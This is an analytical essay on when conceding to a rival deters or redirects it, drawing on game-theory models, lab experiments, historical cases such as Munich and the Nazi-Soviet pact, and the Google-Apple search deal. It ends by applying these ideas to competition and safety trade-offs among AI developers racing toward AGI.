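In these models the defender worries about a second challenger, but the first may also return after making a small attack to see how the defender responds. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian 2024, working paper) models a small attack that a larger one may follow, and defines appeasement as leaving the small attack unpunished.

The defender loses 1 from the small attack and c from the larger one. An ordinary challenger gains a from the small attack and 1 from the larger one, and attacks only if it expects to profit. With probability π the challenger is instead "committed", meaning that it makes the small attack whatever the consequences and then tries to withdraw. With probability λ it fails, and the larger attack goes ahead.

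Before any of this happens, the defender announces how it will punish each attack. Each unit of punishment lowers its own payoff by ψ. It can secretly abandon its announcement, but doing so also lowers its payoff.

Suppose π = 0.2, λ = 0.5, a = 0.5, c = 4 and ψ = 1. If the defender never punishes anyone, an ordinary challenger makes both attacks, and a committed one stops after the first attack half the time. The second, larger attack therefore happens 90% of the time, and the defender's expected payoff is −1 − 0.9 × 4 = −4.6.

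Suppose the defender instead announces that it will let a first attack pass but punish a second one by 1.5. An ordinary challenger would gain 0.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 0 from making both attacks, so it has no reason to start. Attacking once and then trying to withdraw would be worse, since the withdrawal would fail half the time and the challenger would be punished anyway.

That leaves the committed challenger, which appears 20% of the time. The defender loses 0.2 on average from its first attack. Half of the time, the challenger then fails to withdraw, and the defender loses 4 from the larger attack and another 1.5 from carrying out the punishment. This adds 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55 to the expected loss, so the defender's total expected payoff is −0.75.

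Letting the first attack pass doesn't deter anyone by itself; the challenger must also believe the announcement. Carrying out the announced plan lowers the defender's payoff by 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 on average, so abandoning it must reduce its payoff by at least as much. Otherwise the defender will drop the plan, the challenger will expect this, and the defender's payoff will return to −4.6.

The defender does better by waiting than by punishing the first attack by 1.5, because waiting lets it find out which challengers stop. Punishing the first attack would keep an ordinary challenger away just as well, but the defender would then punish every committed challenger, including the half that were about to withdraw, and would expect −0.9 instead of −0.75.

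#### Whether waiting reveals weakness

Levine and Ohanian then let the defender be strong or weak, depending on how much it loses by punishing. Suppose a strong defender loses 1 for each unit of punishment it inflicts, and a weak one loses 10. A weak defender now expects to lose 1.5 by keeping to the announcement. If it would lose more by abandoning the announcement, both types keep to it and let the first attack pass. This is a pooling equilibrium, which means both types do the same thing at first and the challenger can't tell them apart.

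If a defender loses only 0.3 by abandoning the announcement, a weak one will secretly do so, and the challenger has to fear only strong defenders. If half of all defenders are strong, an announced punishment of 3 still averages 1.5, and a strong defender is just willing to carry it out. If strong defenders are any rarer, the announced punishment has to be so large that even they would abandon it, and waiting no longer deters an ordinary challenger.

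A strong defender may then have to prove itself by punishing the first attack, which leads to a separating equilibrium. The punishment must be large enough that a weak defender won't copy it. For example, if passing for strong would save a weak defender 3 in later damage, a punishment of slightly more than 0.3 is enough, because a weak defender would lose more than 3 by inflicting it and a strong one only about 0.3. A defender that doesn't punish the first attack reveals that it is weak, and an ordinary challenger goes on to the larger attack.

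Levine and Ohanian call appeasement a sign of strength in the pooling equilibrium. That seems overstated, because weak defenders also wait, so an onlooker who sees a defender wait learns nothing about whether it is strong or weak. Still, waiting is consistent with strength, which is enough to rebut the claim that it always looks weak.

The separating equilibrium doesn't give a defender much reason to punish early, either. An ordinary challenger always makes the first attack in that equilibrium, to find out what kind of defender it faces. In the pooling equilibrium, a strong defender suffers that attack only from committed challengers.

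This is hard to apply to a live dispute. Levine and Ohanian treat Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus and Russia's 2014 moves into Crimea and the Donbas as similar first attacks that met little response. They class Turkey as a challenger that wanted only what it took, because no larger attack followed, and Russia as one with wider aims, because it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. But those labels depend on later events, so a government deciding how to respond in 2014 didn't have them.

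### Why a target may refuse to concede anything

A party that expects its rival to start another dispute may refuse to concede. Sechser shows this by adding a possible second dispute to his model of demands made under threat of war.

Suppose a coercer demands part of a prize worth 1 and has a 50% chance of winning a war over it. War would lower a weak target's payoff by 0.3 and a tough target's by 0.1, and the coercer doesn't know which type it faces. If the coercer could never make another demand, a weak target would give up as much as 0.8, because it expects only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 from war. A tough target expects 0.4 from war, so it would give up no more than 0.6.

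The calculation changes if there is a second prize, worth only half as much today because the second dispute may never happen. The coercer demands 0.75 of the first prize. If a weak target agrees, it keeps 0.25 but shows that it is weak. The coercer will then demand 0.8 of the second prize, leaving the target 0.2, which is worth 0.1 today, for a total of 0.35. If the target refuses, it gets 0.2 from the war, but the coercer concludes that it is tough and demands only 0.6 of the second prize. The target keeps 0.4, which is worth 0.2 today, for a total of 0.4. So the weak target fights over a demand it would have accepted if it were the last.

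To win a concession without a war, the coercer would have to reduce its first demand to 0.7. If it could credibly promise to stop after one concession, it could demand 0.8. Such a promise would be worth 0.1 to the coercer, but the target knows that the coercer would gain by breaking it once it had received the concession.

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that powerful coercers often underestimate how much giving in would damage a target's reputation. As a result, they don't lower their demands, and they offer too little to make up for the damage.

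Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, think the target refuses because it expects more demands whatever it does, and might as well keep what it has for now. Greater power makes a coercer's threats more believable but its promises less so, since a state that can easily win a war has little reason to stop making demands. This is a simpler explanation than Sechser's, in which the target refuses in order to change what the coercer believes.

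If the rival would moderate its demands after meeting resistance, a potential conceder can accept the risks of refusing now in return for facing smaller demands later. If the rival will return regardless, refusing only delays it, and the potential conceder has to judge whether delay works in its favor.

Cebul and colleagues tested their argument in a 2018 survey that asked 1,028 Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China. When China was more powerful, respondents found its threats more believable and its promises less believable. A record of restraint made the promises more believable, and respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when they believed both its threats and its promises. The respondents were members of the public reading about an invented crisis, so the survey is better evidence of how people reason than of what governments do.

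Libya shows how much such a promise can matter and how long it may have to last. According to Cebul and colleagues, before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his nuclear programme, he repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States intervened against his regime, which they say arguably breached those assurances.

#### When giving in reveals nothing

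In Sechser's model, the coercer doesn't always learn something when the target gives in. Suppose war would reduce the coercer's payoff by 0.1. If the coercer thinks the target is at least 50% likely to be tough, it will ask for 0.6 rather than risk a larger demand. Both weak and tough targets accept 0.6, so accepting it doesn't change the target's reputation. A target reveals that it is weak by agreeing to more than a tough one would.

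A party planning a voluntary concession can apply the same test by asking whether a party known to be tough would make it in the same position. In the worked case with three budgets, a tough party would, because conceding 0.21 to redirect the rival leaves the conceder better off whether or not it fears a fight. A concession that made sense only for a frightened party would reveal more about the conceder.

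Sechser leaves third parties out of his model and acknowledges this as a limitation. A third party makes the rival's promise less important, but only while the rival finds the third party's front more attractive. If the rival finishes there and returns, it will still remember what the conceder gave up the first time.

### What to establish before conceding

The conceder should first count only the parties that will hear of the concession and could press the conceder over something comparable. A shop that gives way to its landlord over parking spaces needn't worry about its suppliers, but it should worry if the same landlord owns the premises of its other four branches. The conceder should also count the third party that the rival turns to, since that party has just learned that the conceder will make concessions to be left alone. Keeping a concession secret reduces the number of parties to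 consider.

Next, the conceder needs to find out whether resisting now would use up resources it will need later. In Treisman's terms, would fighting the next challenger still be worthwhile after fighting this one? If the conceder can replace its losses before the next challenge, the chain-store argument applies and a concession is more dangerous. It also needs to know whether the next challenger would notice that the conceder's resources were depleted. A company that has spent its legal budget on one lawsuit may still deter a second plaintiff who hasn't seen its accounts.

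The conceder also needs to know what would show that the rival's aims are limited, such as sending its reservists home, and how soon that would happen. In Levine and Ohanian's example, waiting to punish was worth 0.15 to the defender because half of the committed challengers withdrew. If only a tenth of them managed to withdraw, waiting would be worth 0.03. The defender would then learn so little by waiting that even a small loss of strength in the meantime, the danger Powell describes, could make it better to act at once.

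## Comparing the predictions with experiments and history

In theory, a concession in a two-party contest doesn't help the party that makes it, but it can help if the rival can turn to a third party instead. Experiments test the two-party prediction better than history does, because researchers can randomly assign who can concede. Nearly all the evidence on contests with a third party comes from history.

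### Paying an attacker in the laboratory

Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Transfers Reduce but Do Not Eliminate Conflict*, recruited 144 people online and put them in 72 pairs, each with an attacker and a defender. Both players received 30 units at the start of each of 15 rounds and chose how many to spend on the contest. Both lost whatever they spent. If the attacker spent more than the defender, the attacker took everything the defender had left. Otherwise, each player kept their unspent units.

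In half the pairs, the defender could first give some of its units to the attacker, who was free to use them for the attack. A defender who expects the attacker to care only about money should never do this, because it gives the attacker more to attack with and leaves less for defence. But defenders gave units in about 20% of rounds, and 8.8 units on average when they did, although 13 of the 36 defenders who had the option never used it.

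Players in the pairs with this option spent about 5.6 units less per round on the contest, which looks like a success for appeasement. Yet attackers didn't attack less in the rounds when they received a payment, and they won more of those rounds. These averages come from the statistical estimates of Reddmann and colleagues:

| Average per round | Attacker spends | Defender spends | Attacker wins | Attacker earns | Defender earns |
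|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender can't pay | 16.2 | 18.8 | 35% | 18.8 | 6.2 |
| Defender can pay but doesn't | 10.2 | 12.5 | 31% | 26.2 | 11.1 |
| Defender pays | 10.8 | 8.1 | 48% | 35.0 | 6.3 |

Both results can be true because most of the fall in spending came in rounds without a payment. Payments were made in only a fifth of rounds, so even if each one had completely stopped the attack in that round, the average attack would have fallen by about 3 units, much less than it actually did.

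It is unclear why attackers were calmer even when they received nothing. They may have held back in the hope of another payment, or a payment in one round may have improved relations in later ones. People may also treat a contest as less hostile when it includes a peaceful move. Comparing the 13 pairs whose defender never paid with the pairs whose defender had no option to pay would help separate these explanations.

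Attackers won more often after a payment because defenders spent 4.4 units less on defence when they paid, while attackers spent about as much as before.

The comparison between paid and unpaid rounds is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups of pairs. Reddmann and colleagues randomly assigned which pairs had the option to pay, but defenders chose when to use it. If they paid when they expected a heavy attack, some payments may have prevented worse attacks.

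Attackers also varied widely around this average. Of the 23 who received at least one payment, 11 spent about 7 units less in paid rounds than in unpaid ones, and 12 spent nearly 7 more. Reddmann and colleagues take this as a sign that some attackers can be appeased and others exploit appeasement. But these attackers were paid in fewer than five rounds each on average, so chance alone would have put some of them in each group.

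#### Which attackers respond to payment

To learn more about these differences, Reddmann and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which people stated in advance what they would do in each situation. Attackers said how much they would spend after payments of 0 to 30 units, in steps of 5. The researchers excluded 35 attackers and 4 defenders whose answers suggested carelessness or confusion, which left 85 attackers and 117 defenders for the analysis.

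Defenders paid the attacker in 43% of their decisions. When they did, they expected the attacker to spend about 1.1 units less, and they cut their own defence spending by 2.8 units. But almost nine in ten payments were of 5 or 10 units, and attackers planned to spend slightly more on average if they received those amounts (11.8 and 11.3 units) than if they received nothing (10.6).

Attack spending fell steeply once payments reached 15, though not necessarily because attackers were grateful. A defender who has given away 15 units has only 15 left, so the attacker can be sure of winning by spending 16. The attacker also has less to gain.

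Participants then made six choices about dividing money with another person. Based on these choices, 47 attackers were classed as prosocial and 38 as selfish. The prosocial attackers planned to spend less at every payment level, and the gap looked widest for payments of 5 to 15. Reddmann and colleagues conclude that prosocial attackers respond better to payment.

Their regression offers less support for this. More prosocial attackers attacked less hard when the defender paid nothing, and their difference from less prosocial attackers shrank as the payment grew. A conceder who knows its rival's character may therefore have a good idea of how hard the rival will attack, but not know whether a payment would change that.

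### When the recipient can take the money and fight

A payment is more effective if accepting it rules out a fight. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, had students compete in pairs for a prize worth 60, with new partners in each of 30 rounds. Each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending, and neither player got their spending back. In equilibrium, each would spend 15 and expect to earn 15. They actually spent about 29 each, so together they earned almost nothing.

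In some sessions, one player could offer the other a payment before the contest. If the offer was binding, a player who accepted it gave up its claim to the prize, which made the deal a trade. If the offer was non-binding, the recipient could keep the payment and fight anyway, which is closer to a pure concession. Theory predicts that binding offers always prevent a fight and that nobody makes non-binding ones.

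| | Binding payments | Non-binding payments |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Pairs that avoided the contest | 68% | 14% |
| Joint earnings (1.4 without payments) | 42.8 | 18.7 |

Players made a non-binding offer more than two thirds of the time, but at most about one in five of these offers led to peace. Those that did averaged 24.8, close to an equal split of the prize.

Even when non-binding payments failed to prevent a contest, they reduced spending on it. Kimbrough and Sheremeta attribute 61% of the gain in joint earnings to lower spending in the contests that went ahead. Givers who had offered more spent less on the contest, but the size of the offer had no clear effect on what recipients spent. In both laboratories, then, making a concession restrained the giver more reliably than the recipient.

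Recipients also turned down about a third of the binding offers. The rejected offers averaged 23.3, although players who fought in those sessions earned only 3.5 on average. People who made low offers tended to reject more of them when the roles were reversed, and Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some preferred conflict. In the model, a rival changes course as soon as doing so is slightly more profitable. A concession calculated to be just large enough may therefore fail with real people, who may refuse a profitable offer that seems unfair.

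Being able to make a binding promise also helps when power is shifting, though again less than theory predicts. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a rising player and a declining player divide a sum worth 1 in each of two rounds. The rising player makes an offer, and the declining player either accepts it or fights for both rounds' sums, worth 2 in total. Suppose the declining player has an 80% chance of winning now and fighting costs it 0.3. War is then worth 1.3 to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 1 in the first round and will have no reason to be generous in the second, so in theory the declining player attacks at once. If the rising player can bind itself to a second payment, theory predicts peace.

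In the laboratory, binding promises made wars less common but didn't end them. Wars also became rarer when the players could exchange messages or met the same partner repeatedly. They almost disappeared when fighting was very costly and the rising player offered as much as it could in the first round.

### Giving the attacker something else to do

None of these attackers could use their resources elsewhere. *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict* (Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing such an option by letting both sides earn money through production. The study followed 121 pairs over 60 rounds and gave each player 20 units per round. In 59 pairs, players could also invest in production and receive 30 units if they invested enough. The required investment was randomly set at 9 or 17 units.

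With this option available, attackers' average spending on the contest fell from 7.9 units to 4.5, and defenders' fell from 8.8 to 5.2. Attacks were smaller but not significantly less frequent or less successful. Both sides earned more, and the attackers' lead in earnings grew from about 8 units a round to 15, because defenders had to keep guarding against attacks while attackers could concentrate on production.

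Theory predicts that giving attackers the option to produce will cause almost no change in the average attack, from 4.96 units to 4.90. Attackers without the option spent much more than predicted, while those with it spent roughly the predicted amount. The option seems to have removed their excess aggression and left the profitable part. Reddmann (2024) reports in *Peaceful alternatives to asymmetric conflict* that players also stopped overspending when defenders could make payments.

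An alternative to conflict can increase aggression if it is hard to use. In the model of Reddmann and colleagues, production draws attackers away from conflict when it requires few resources, but attracts them to conflict when it requires many, because a defender who invests heavily in production has something worth taking and little left to protect it.

The alternative to attacking also has to be reliable. Reddmann describes a further experiment with two groups of three people, in which members could contribute to their group's shared project or to a contest between the groups. When the attacking group's project gave unpredictable returns, its members put less into the project and more into attacks, although the average return was unchanged. The defenders spent more in response, so the extra attacks gained the attackers nothing.

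Production takes nothing from a third party, so these experiments can't show who loses when a rival turns elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a defender makes a concession and the attacker can turn on someone else. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by giving three players the budgets and values of the earlier worked case and checking whether attackers switch targets once the gift passes 0.20.

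### Britain's concessions and Spain's wars

Historical cases often involve third parties, but they are weaker evidence than experiments in other ways. People remember the concessions that came before a disaster or a famous success and forget those that changed nothing, so the well-known cases are not a random sample. We also can't observe what the rival would have done without the concession. The cases can still show whether the patterns in the theory occur at all, and which details the models leave out.

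Between 1895 and 1903, Britain gave way to the United States three times. It agreed to arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana after President Grover Cleveland threatened to resist any British occupation of the disputed land. It also accepted America's right to build a canal across Central America and most of the American position on the Alaska-Canada border.

Britain gave up less than this suggests. The arbitrators awarded it about nine tenths of the land that Venezuela claimed. Canada suffered the clearest loss when the British member of the Alaska tribunal voted with the three Americans against the two Canadians.

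The peace lasted, but Britain probably did not redirect the United States. Levine and Ohanian describe America as a challenger that wanted to be the sole power in its hemisphere and had no ambitions in places such as India. If so, the concessions gave the United States what it wanted.

At the time, a London newspaper, the *Saturday Review*, warned that constant surrender would bring further demands. Two more disputes followed the first, but Treisman cites the political scientist Stephen Rock, who found no evidence that conceding on one issue led to harsher American demands on another.

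Treisman's model, in which a defender concedes to save strength for later challengers, fits events after Britain yielded in the Venezuelan affair. When British and French forces met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down, so the French evidently hadn't concluded from Venezuela that Britain would always yield. But France had a much weaker navy and was in the middle of the Dreyfus affair, so it might have backed down whatever Britain had done in Venezuela.

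Treisman contrasts Britain with Spain under Philip IV, whose ministers thought that losing one possession would lead to the loss of the others. Spain fought in Bohemia, the Netherlands and Italy, and went to war with France. Its funding for the army in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured its treasure fleet in 1628 and occupied part of Brazil in 1630. By 1640 Catalonia and Portugal were in revolt.

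Spain's decline shows how damaging it can be to fight everyone, but it doesn't show that concessions would have worked. Spain had tried a concession in 1609, when it signed a twelve-year truce with the Dutch. Critics in Madrid later complained that the Dutch had used those years to expand overseas, which mostly hurt Portugal's empire, also ruled by the Spanish king. Treisman notes that plague, drought and economic depression contributed to the decline too, and he offers the two empires as illustrations of his argument, not as a test of it.

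### Bismarck and Tunisia

Germany's policy towards France after 1871 is a clearer attempt at redirection. Germany had defeated France and annexed Alsace and much of Lorraine, and its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, wanted to distract the French from recovering them. At the Congress of Berlin in 1878 he let them know that Germany wouldn't object if they took Tunisia. The following January he told the French ambassador that the Tunisian pear was ripe for picking. France invaded Tunisia in 1881 and made it a protectorate.

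Bismarck gave up very little, since Germany had no claim to Tunisia and lost only the freedom to object to France taking it. In the General Lotto model, the conceder hands over a prize of its own, whereas Germany encouraged France to take someone else's territory.

Tunisia lost its independence, and Italy lost a territory where it had many more settlers than France did. The Italians were angry mainly at France, and in 1882 Italy joined Germany and Austria-Hungary in the Triple Alliance. The harm to Italy therefore brought Germany an extra benefit, because Italy blamed Germany's rival.

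The French turn towards colonies lasted a few years. Jules Ferry, the prime minister most associated with it, lost office in 1885 after a military setback in Vietnam. In 1887, a border incident brought France and Germany close to war while the popular General Georges Boulanger was calling for revenge. French nationalists had never accepted colonies as a substitute for the lost provinces, and accused Ferry of serving Bismarck's interests.

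Historians disagree about how much Bismarck's encouragement mattered. France already ruled neighbouring Algeria, French investors had money in Tunisia, and the government feared that Italy would get there first. Britain had also told the French that it wouldn't stand in their way. France waited almost three years after Bismarck's offer, which suggests that the offer alone was not enough. Most likely he made an existing option easier, and France acted when its own reasons became pressing.

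### Munich

In September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could have the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where about three million German speakers lived. Again, the side making the concession gave away something that belonged to others. Czechoslovakia had no seat at the Munich conference, and it lost most of its border fortifications along with the land.

The Munich Agreement changed Germany's course for a while. Adolf Hitler had ordered his army to be ready to attack Czechoslovakia by 1 October 1938, but he took the Sudetenland without a war instead. Less than six months later his troops occupied Prague, and in September 1939 they invaded Poland.

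The concession also strengthened Germany. Without the fortifications, the rest of Czechoslovakia could hardly defend itself, and when Germany occupied it, Germany gained large stocks of weapons and a major arms industry. Three of the ten armoured divisions that attacked France in 1940 relied heavily on Czech-built tanks.

Levine and Ohanian use the Sudetenland to illustrate a challenger with limited aims, who would want to protect the German speakers there but have no ambitions in the rest of Czechoslovakia or in Poland. Few people could still believe that Hitler's aims were this limited once German troops entered Prague, but by then Germany already held the Sudetenland's fortifications.

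Besides uncertainty about Hitler's aims, limited military resources could also explain Britain's policy. Treisman points out that Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister at Munich, had argued as early as 1934 for spending less on the empire's defences and more on an air force to deter Germany. In December 1937 the heads of the armed forces warned that Britain was too weak to hold off Germany, Italy and Japan together, and advised the government to seek more allies and reduce the number of its enemies.

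Britain's shortage of resources explains why it wanted to appease a rival, but it is a weaker argument for choosing Germany. In the 1890s Britain had yielded on minor matters to a distant rival and saved its strength for more dangerous ones. At Munich it gave Germany, the most dangerous of its three rivals, the defences of Czechoslovakia, which might have fought on Britain's side.

A more contentious claim is that Chamberlain meant to turn Germany east, against the Soviet Union. Soviet historians argued this for decades, and a minority of Western writers agree. Some British politicians liked the idea of a war between the two countries. Stanley Baldwin, Chamberlain's predecessor, told a group of members of parliament in 1936 that it wouldn't break his heart if Hitler moved east.

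Most historians reject the claim because the records of Chamberlain's government show that it feared war and hoped for a general settlement in Europe, and they contain no plan to start a war elsewhere. Britain's promise in March 1939 to defend Poland, which lay between Germany and the Soviet Union, is also hard to reconcile with such a plan.

Historians also dispute whether the delay helped Britain. By September 1939 it had many more modern fighter aircraft and a better radar network. But Germany had rearmed as well, and the Czechoslovak army no longer existed.

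### The German-Soviet pact

On 23 August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union promised not to attack each other and secretly divided eastern Europe. The pact was a trade, since both sides gave something, but it was also the Soviet Union's attempt to keep a dangerous rival busy elsewhere. The Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, gave up the option of joining Britain and France against Germany and agreed to supply it with raw materials.

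Over the next 22 months the Soviet Union delivered well over a million tonnes of grain and close to 900,000 tonnes of oil, as well as cotton, manganese and other materials that the British blockade made scarce. Germany sent machinery, weapons and an unfinished warship in return.

Germany attacked Poland in 1939 and Denmark, Norway, the Low Countries and France in 1940. The arrangement harmed those countries, as well as the Baltic states, which lost their independence to the Soviet Union, and Finland and Romania, which lost land to it. Stalin appears to have welcomed the wider war. According to the diary of Georgi Dimitrov, head of the Communist International, Stalin said in September 1939 that he wouldn't mind if the capitalist countries fought hard and weakened one another.

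This plan depended on a long war in the west, but France fell in six weeks. The Soviet army was then the only large one left for Germany to fight on the continent. This matches the danger in the General Lotto example, where the rival finishes with the third party and returns with its whole budget. In December 1940 Hitler ordered his generals to prepare the invasion. The Soviet Union signed a new trade agreement with Germany the following month, and its supply trains were still crossing the border in the hours before the attack on 22 June 1941.

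It is uncertain whether the Nazi-Soviet pact determined Germany's target, since Hitler had ordered plans for an attack on Poland in April 1939, months before the pact was signed. The pact probably did more to make the campaign against France possible, because Germany could move most of its army west without fearing a Soviet attack.

Historians also disagree about whether Stalin had a better choice. His talks with Britain and France had stalled that August, partly because Poland refused to let Soviet troops cross its territory. His defenders argue that he gained almost two years to build up his army. His critics reply that Germany used that time to conquer most of Europe, partly with Soviet oil.

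### Google's payments to Apple

A company can also influence what a potential competitor builds by paying it. Google pays Apple to make its search engine the default in Safari, the browser on Apple's devices. The payments came to about $20 billion in 2022, or roughly a sixth of Apple's operating profit. This is a trade, but it also gives Apple a reason not to build its own search engine.

In August 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that Google's payments to Apple reduced Apple's incentive to launch a rival search engine. Apple had estimated in 2018 that leaving Google would cost it more than $12 billion in revenue over five years, even if it kept 80% of the searches.

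The incentive discourages Apple from building its own search engine, much as a licence can discourage a rival's research, because Apple would have to earn enough from the engine to replace the payments as well as cover the expense of building it. The contract may also have had an effect apart from the money, since from 2016 it required Apple to keep using Google in much the same way as before, which limited how far Apple could answer users' queries with its own suggestions.

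As in the three-party models, others bore much of the cost. Microsoft's chief executive testified that the company was prepared to lose billions of dollars a year to make Bing the default search engine. Mehta also found that Google could raise its text ad prices with little fear of losing advertisers to competitors.

Apple disputes that the payments keep it out of search. Eddy Cue, the executive who negotiated the deal, said in a court filing in December 2024 that a search engine would take billions of dollars and many years to build, and that Apple would rather invest in other things. He had an interest in saying so, since Apple wanted the payments to continue, but the explanation is plausible for a company that earns most of its money from devices.

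Stopping the payments would have helped to show who was right. In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts but allowed it to keep paying for default placement, so his ruling didn't show what Apple would do without the payments.

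## Modelling the contest between AI developers

Apple could take Google's payments and put its effort into phones instead of search. A company that only develops AI has fewer other places to put its effort, so whether a concession can redirect it depends on what it is competing for and which resources it needs to win.

### Prizes, budgets and third parties

The main AI developers each sell general-purpose models, which can write code, answer questions and draft documents. They compete for prizes that include government contracts and the markets for coding tools and consumer assistants such as ChatGPT. They may also be racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Their budgets consist of computing power, researchers and money.

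The third party could be another developer. Suppose A is choosing between a push into coding tools, where B is strong, and a push into consumer assistants, where C is strong. B might make C the more attractive target by leaving part of the coding market to A. The third party could also be a company that doesn't develop AI, such as a seller of office software whose customers A could win.

Computing power fits the concept of a budget in the General Lotto game quite well. A developer can't recover the time its chips sit idle, so over a few months it will use nearly all of them. Money fits less well, because a developer can save it or raise more from investors.

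A more serious difficulty is that one model can serve every market, whereas a unit of budget in the General Lotto game serves only one front. A developer that trains a better general model improves its coding tool, its assistant and its bid for government work at once. If B conceded the coding market, A might reassign only its sales staff and the engineers who adapt the model to programming, and leave its main training work unchanged. A concession should redirect more effort when each market needs separate work, for example when a government customer requires its own secure data centre.

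AGI also differs from the prizes in the three-party game, each of which belongs to a single front. All three developers want to be first to AGI, so A can't pursue it against C alone.

Conceding a market may also strengthen the rival. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points out that users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. A developer with a better internal model can also use it to build the next one faster. Giving A some of B's customers could therefore improve A's products in markets that B wanted to keep.

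Finally, a serious accident with one developer's system could harm all of them, so the contest isn't constant-sum. Two developers could both gain from a concession that lowers the risk of such an accident, even without a third party. Most models of AI races are about this possibility and have no third party in the General Lotto sense.

### When one prize outweighs the rest

If being first to AGI is worth far more than anything else, conceding a smaller market will hardly change a rival's plans. Suppose A, B and C have equal budgets. B's front contains one prize worth 100 and four worth 5 each, and C's front is worth 80. B would have to concede just over 40 to make C the more attractive target. Its four small prizes total only 20, so if B concedes them all, A still targets B, whose expected winnings fall from 60 to 50. Conceding the large prize would redirect A but leave B with at most 20.

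The effect of a concession therefore depends heavily on how a developer values AGI, which outsiders can't observe directly. A developer that needs this year's revenue to pay for next year's chips may care a great deal about coding tools, while another with the same technology and patient investors may treat them as a sideline. The same concession could redirect the first developer and have no effect on the second.

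### When a rival can choose how hard to compete

A rival with a fixed budget can respond to a concession only by reallocating its effort. If effort is costly and the rival chooses how much to exert, a concession can also lower or raise its total effort.

Suppose A and B compete for a market worth 100, and each one's share of the market equals its share of the total spending, as under Tullock's rule. In equilibrium, each spends 25 and makes a profit of 25. If B gives A a fifth of the market, each spends 20 competing for the rest. A stops spending the other 5 rather than moving it to a new target.

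The concession still lowers B's profit, from 25 to 20. But B may want A to slow down for another reason, such as fear of an accident. If each unit that A spends on development adds more than 1 to the damage B expects from accidents, B gains by giving up a fifth of the market.

B could instead keep its claim to the whole market and commit to spending less. A's response depends on whether the two start out equal or B starts out dominant. If both spend 25 and B cuts its spending to 9, A does best to cut its own to 21. If B is dominant and spends 81, A has little chance of a large share and spends only 9. If B then cuts its spending to 49, A's chances improve and it raises its spending to 21.

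Which case applies depends partly on the time period. A developer can do little to change how many chips it has this quarter, so a concession made now will mostly redirect its effort. Over three years, it can order more or fewer chips, and investors may pay for more if they think it can win a larger prize.

### Giving up speed for safety

Much of the modelling of AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As Emery, Park and Trager summarise the model in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), each team has a capability and chooses a safety level. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its technology works rather than causing a disaster.

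The model contains no concessions, but its rules imply how a rival would respond if one team could publicly commit to its safety level first. Suppose A's capability is 0.8 and B's is 0.5. If B chooses a safety level of 0.2, its performance is 0.3, and A can choose a safety level of almost 0.5 and still win. If B raises its safety level to 0.4, A can raise its own to almost 0.7 and still win, which lowers the chance of a disaster from about 50% to about 30%.

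Now let B be the stronger team, with 0.8 to A's 0.5. As long as B's safety level is below 0.3, A can't win even by ignoring safety completely. If B raises its safety level to 0.6, its performance drops to 0.2, and A can win with a safety level just under 0.3. A's victory would carry a 70% chance of disaster, compared with 40% if B won. If a disaster is worth nothing to either team, A will still take this chance when it values its own success more than twice as much as B's success. So a weaker team that slows down lets its rival be more careful, but a leader that slows down too much can let a reckless rival win.

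In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what they call doom. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, they find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This result comes closest to a direct answer about concessions. In the terms used earlier, speed is a strategic complement in this model, and the commitment must be credible, as with a conceded prize.

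The model also has a critical number of firms. Below that number, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI, but above it, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose a firm that stays out faces a 20% chance that the others cause a disaster, which would cost it 100. It expects to lose 20. If it joins, the chance rises to 22%, but the possibility of winning is worth 5 to it, so it expects to lose only 17. Persuading such a firm that AGI will leave it worse off won't make it stop, because it already expects to lose.

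*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions under which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss. As a remedy, it proposes making firms legally liable for harm, which changes a rival's incentives directly and requires no concessions.

The effect of conceding resources also depends on the number of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that below the critical number of firms it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. This suggests that giving a rival computing power might do less harm in a race between two or three developers than in a race between ten. But they vary all firms' resources together, so the result doesn't show what a gift to one firm would do.

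Polborn (2025) had earlier reached a different conclusion about the effect of adding players, which in that model makes them less reckless. All players choose the same level of dangerous activity in equilibrium, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be equilibria. If that is right, a concession that calms a moderate competitor changes nothing as long as a more reckless one remains. The two models give different results on whether crowded races are more dangerous, so a developer considering a concession can't rely on either without knowing which one better describes its industry.

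### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when one firm's decision to stop leads the other to stop too. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each stops permanently. A firm that has stopped keeps earning money from what it has built. Only further development carries a risk of disaster, and the risk depends on the more advanced firm.

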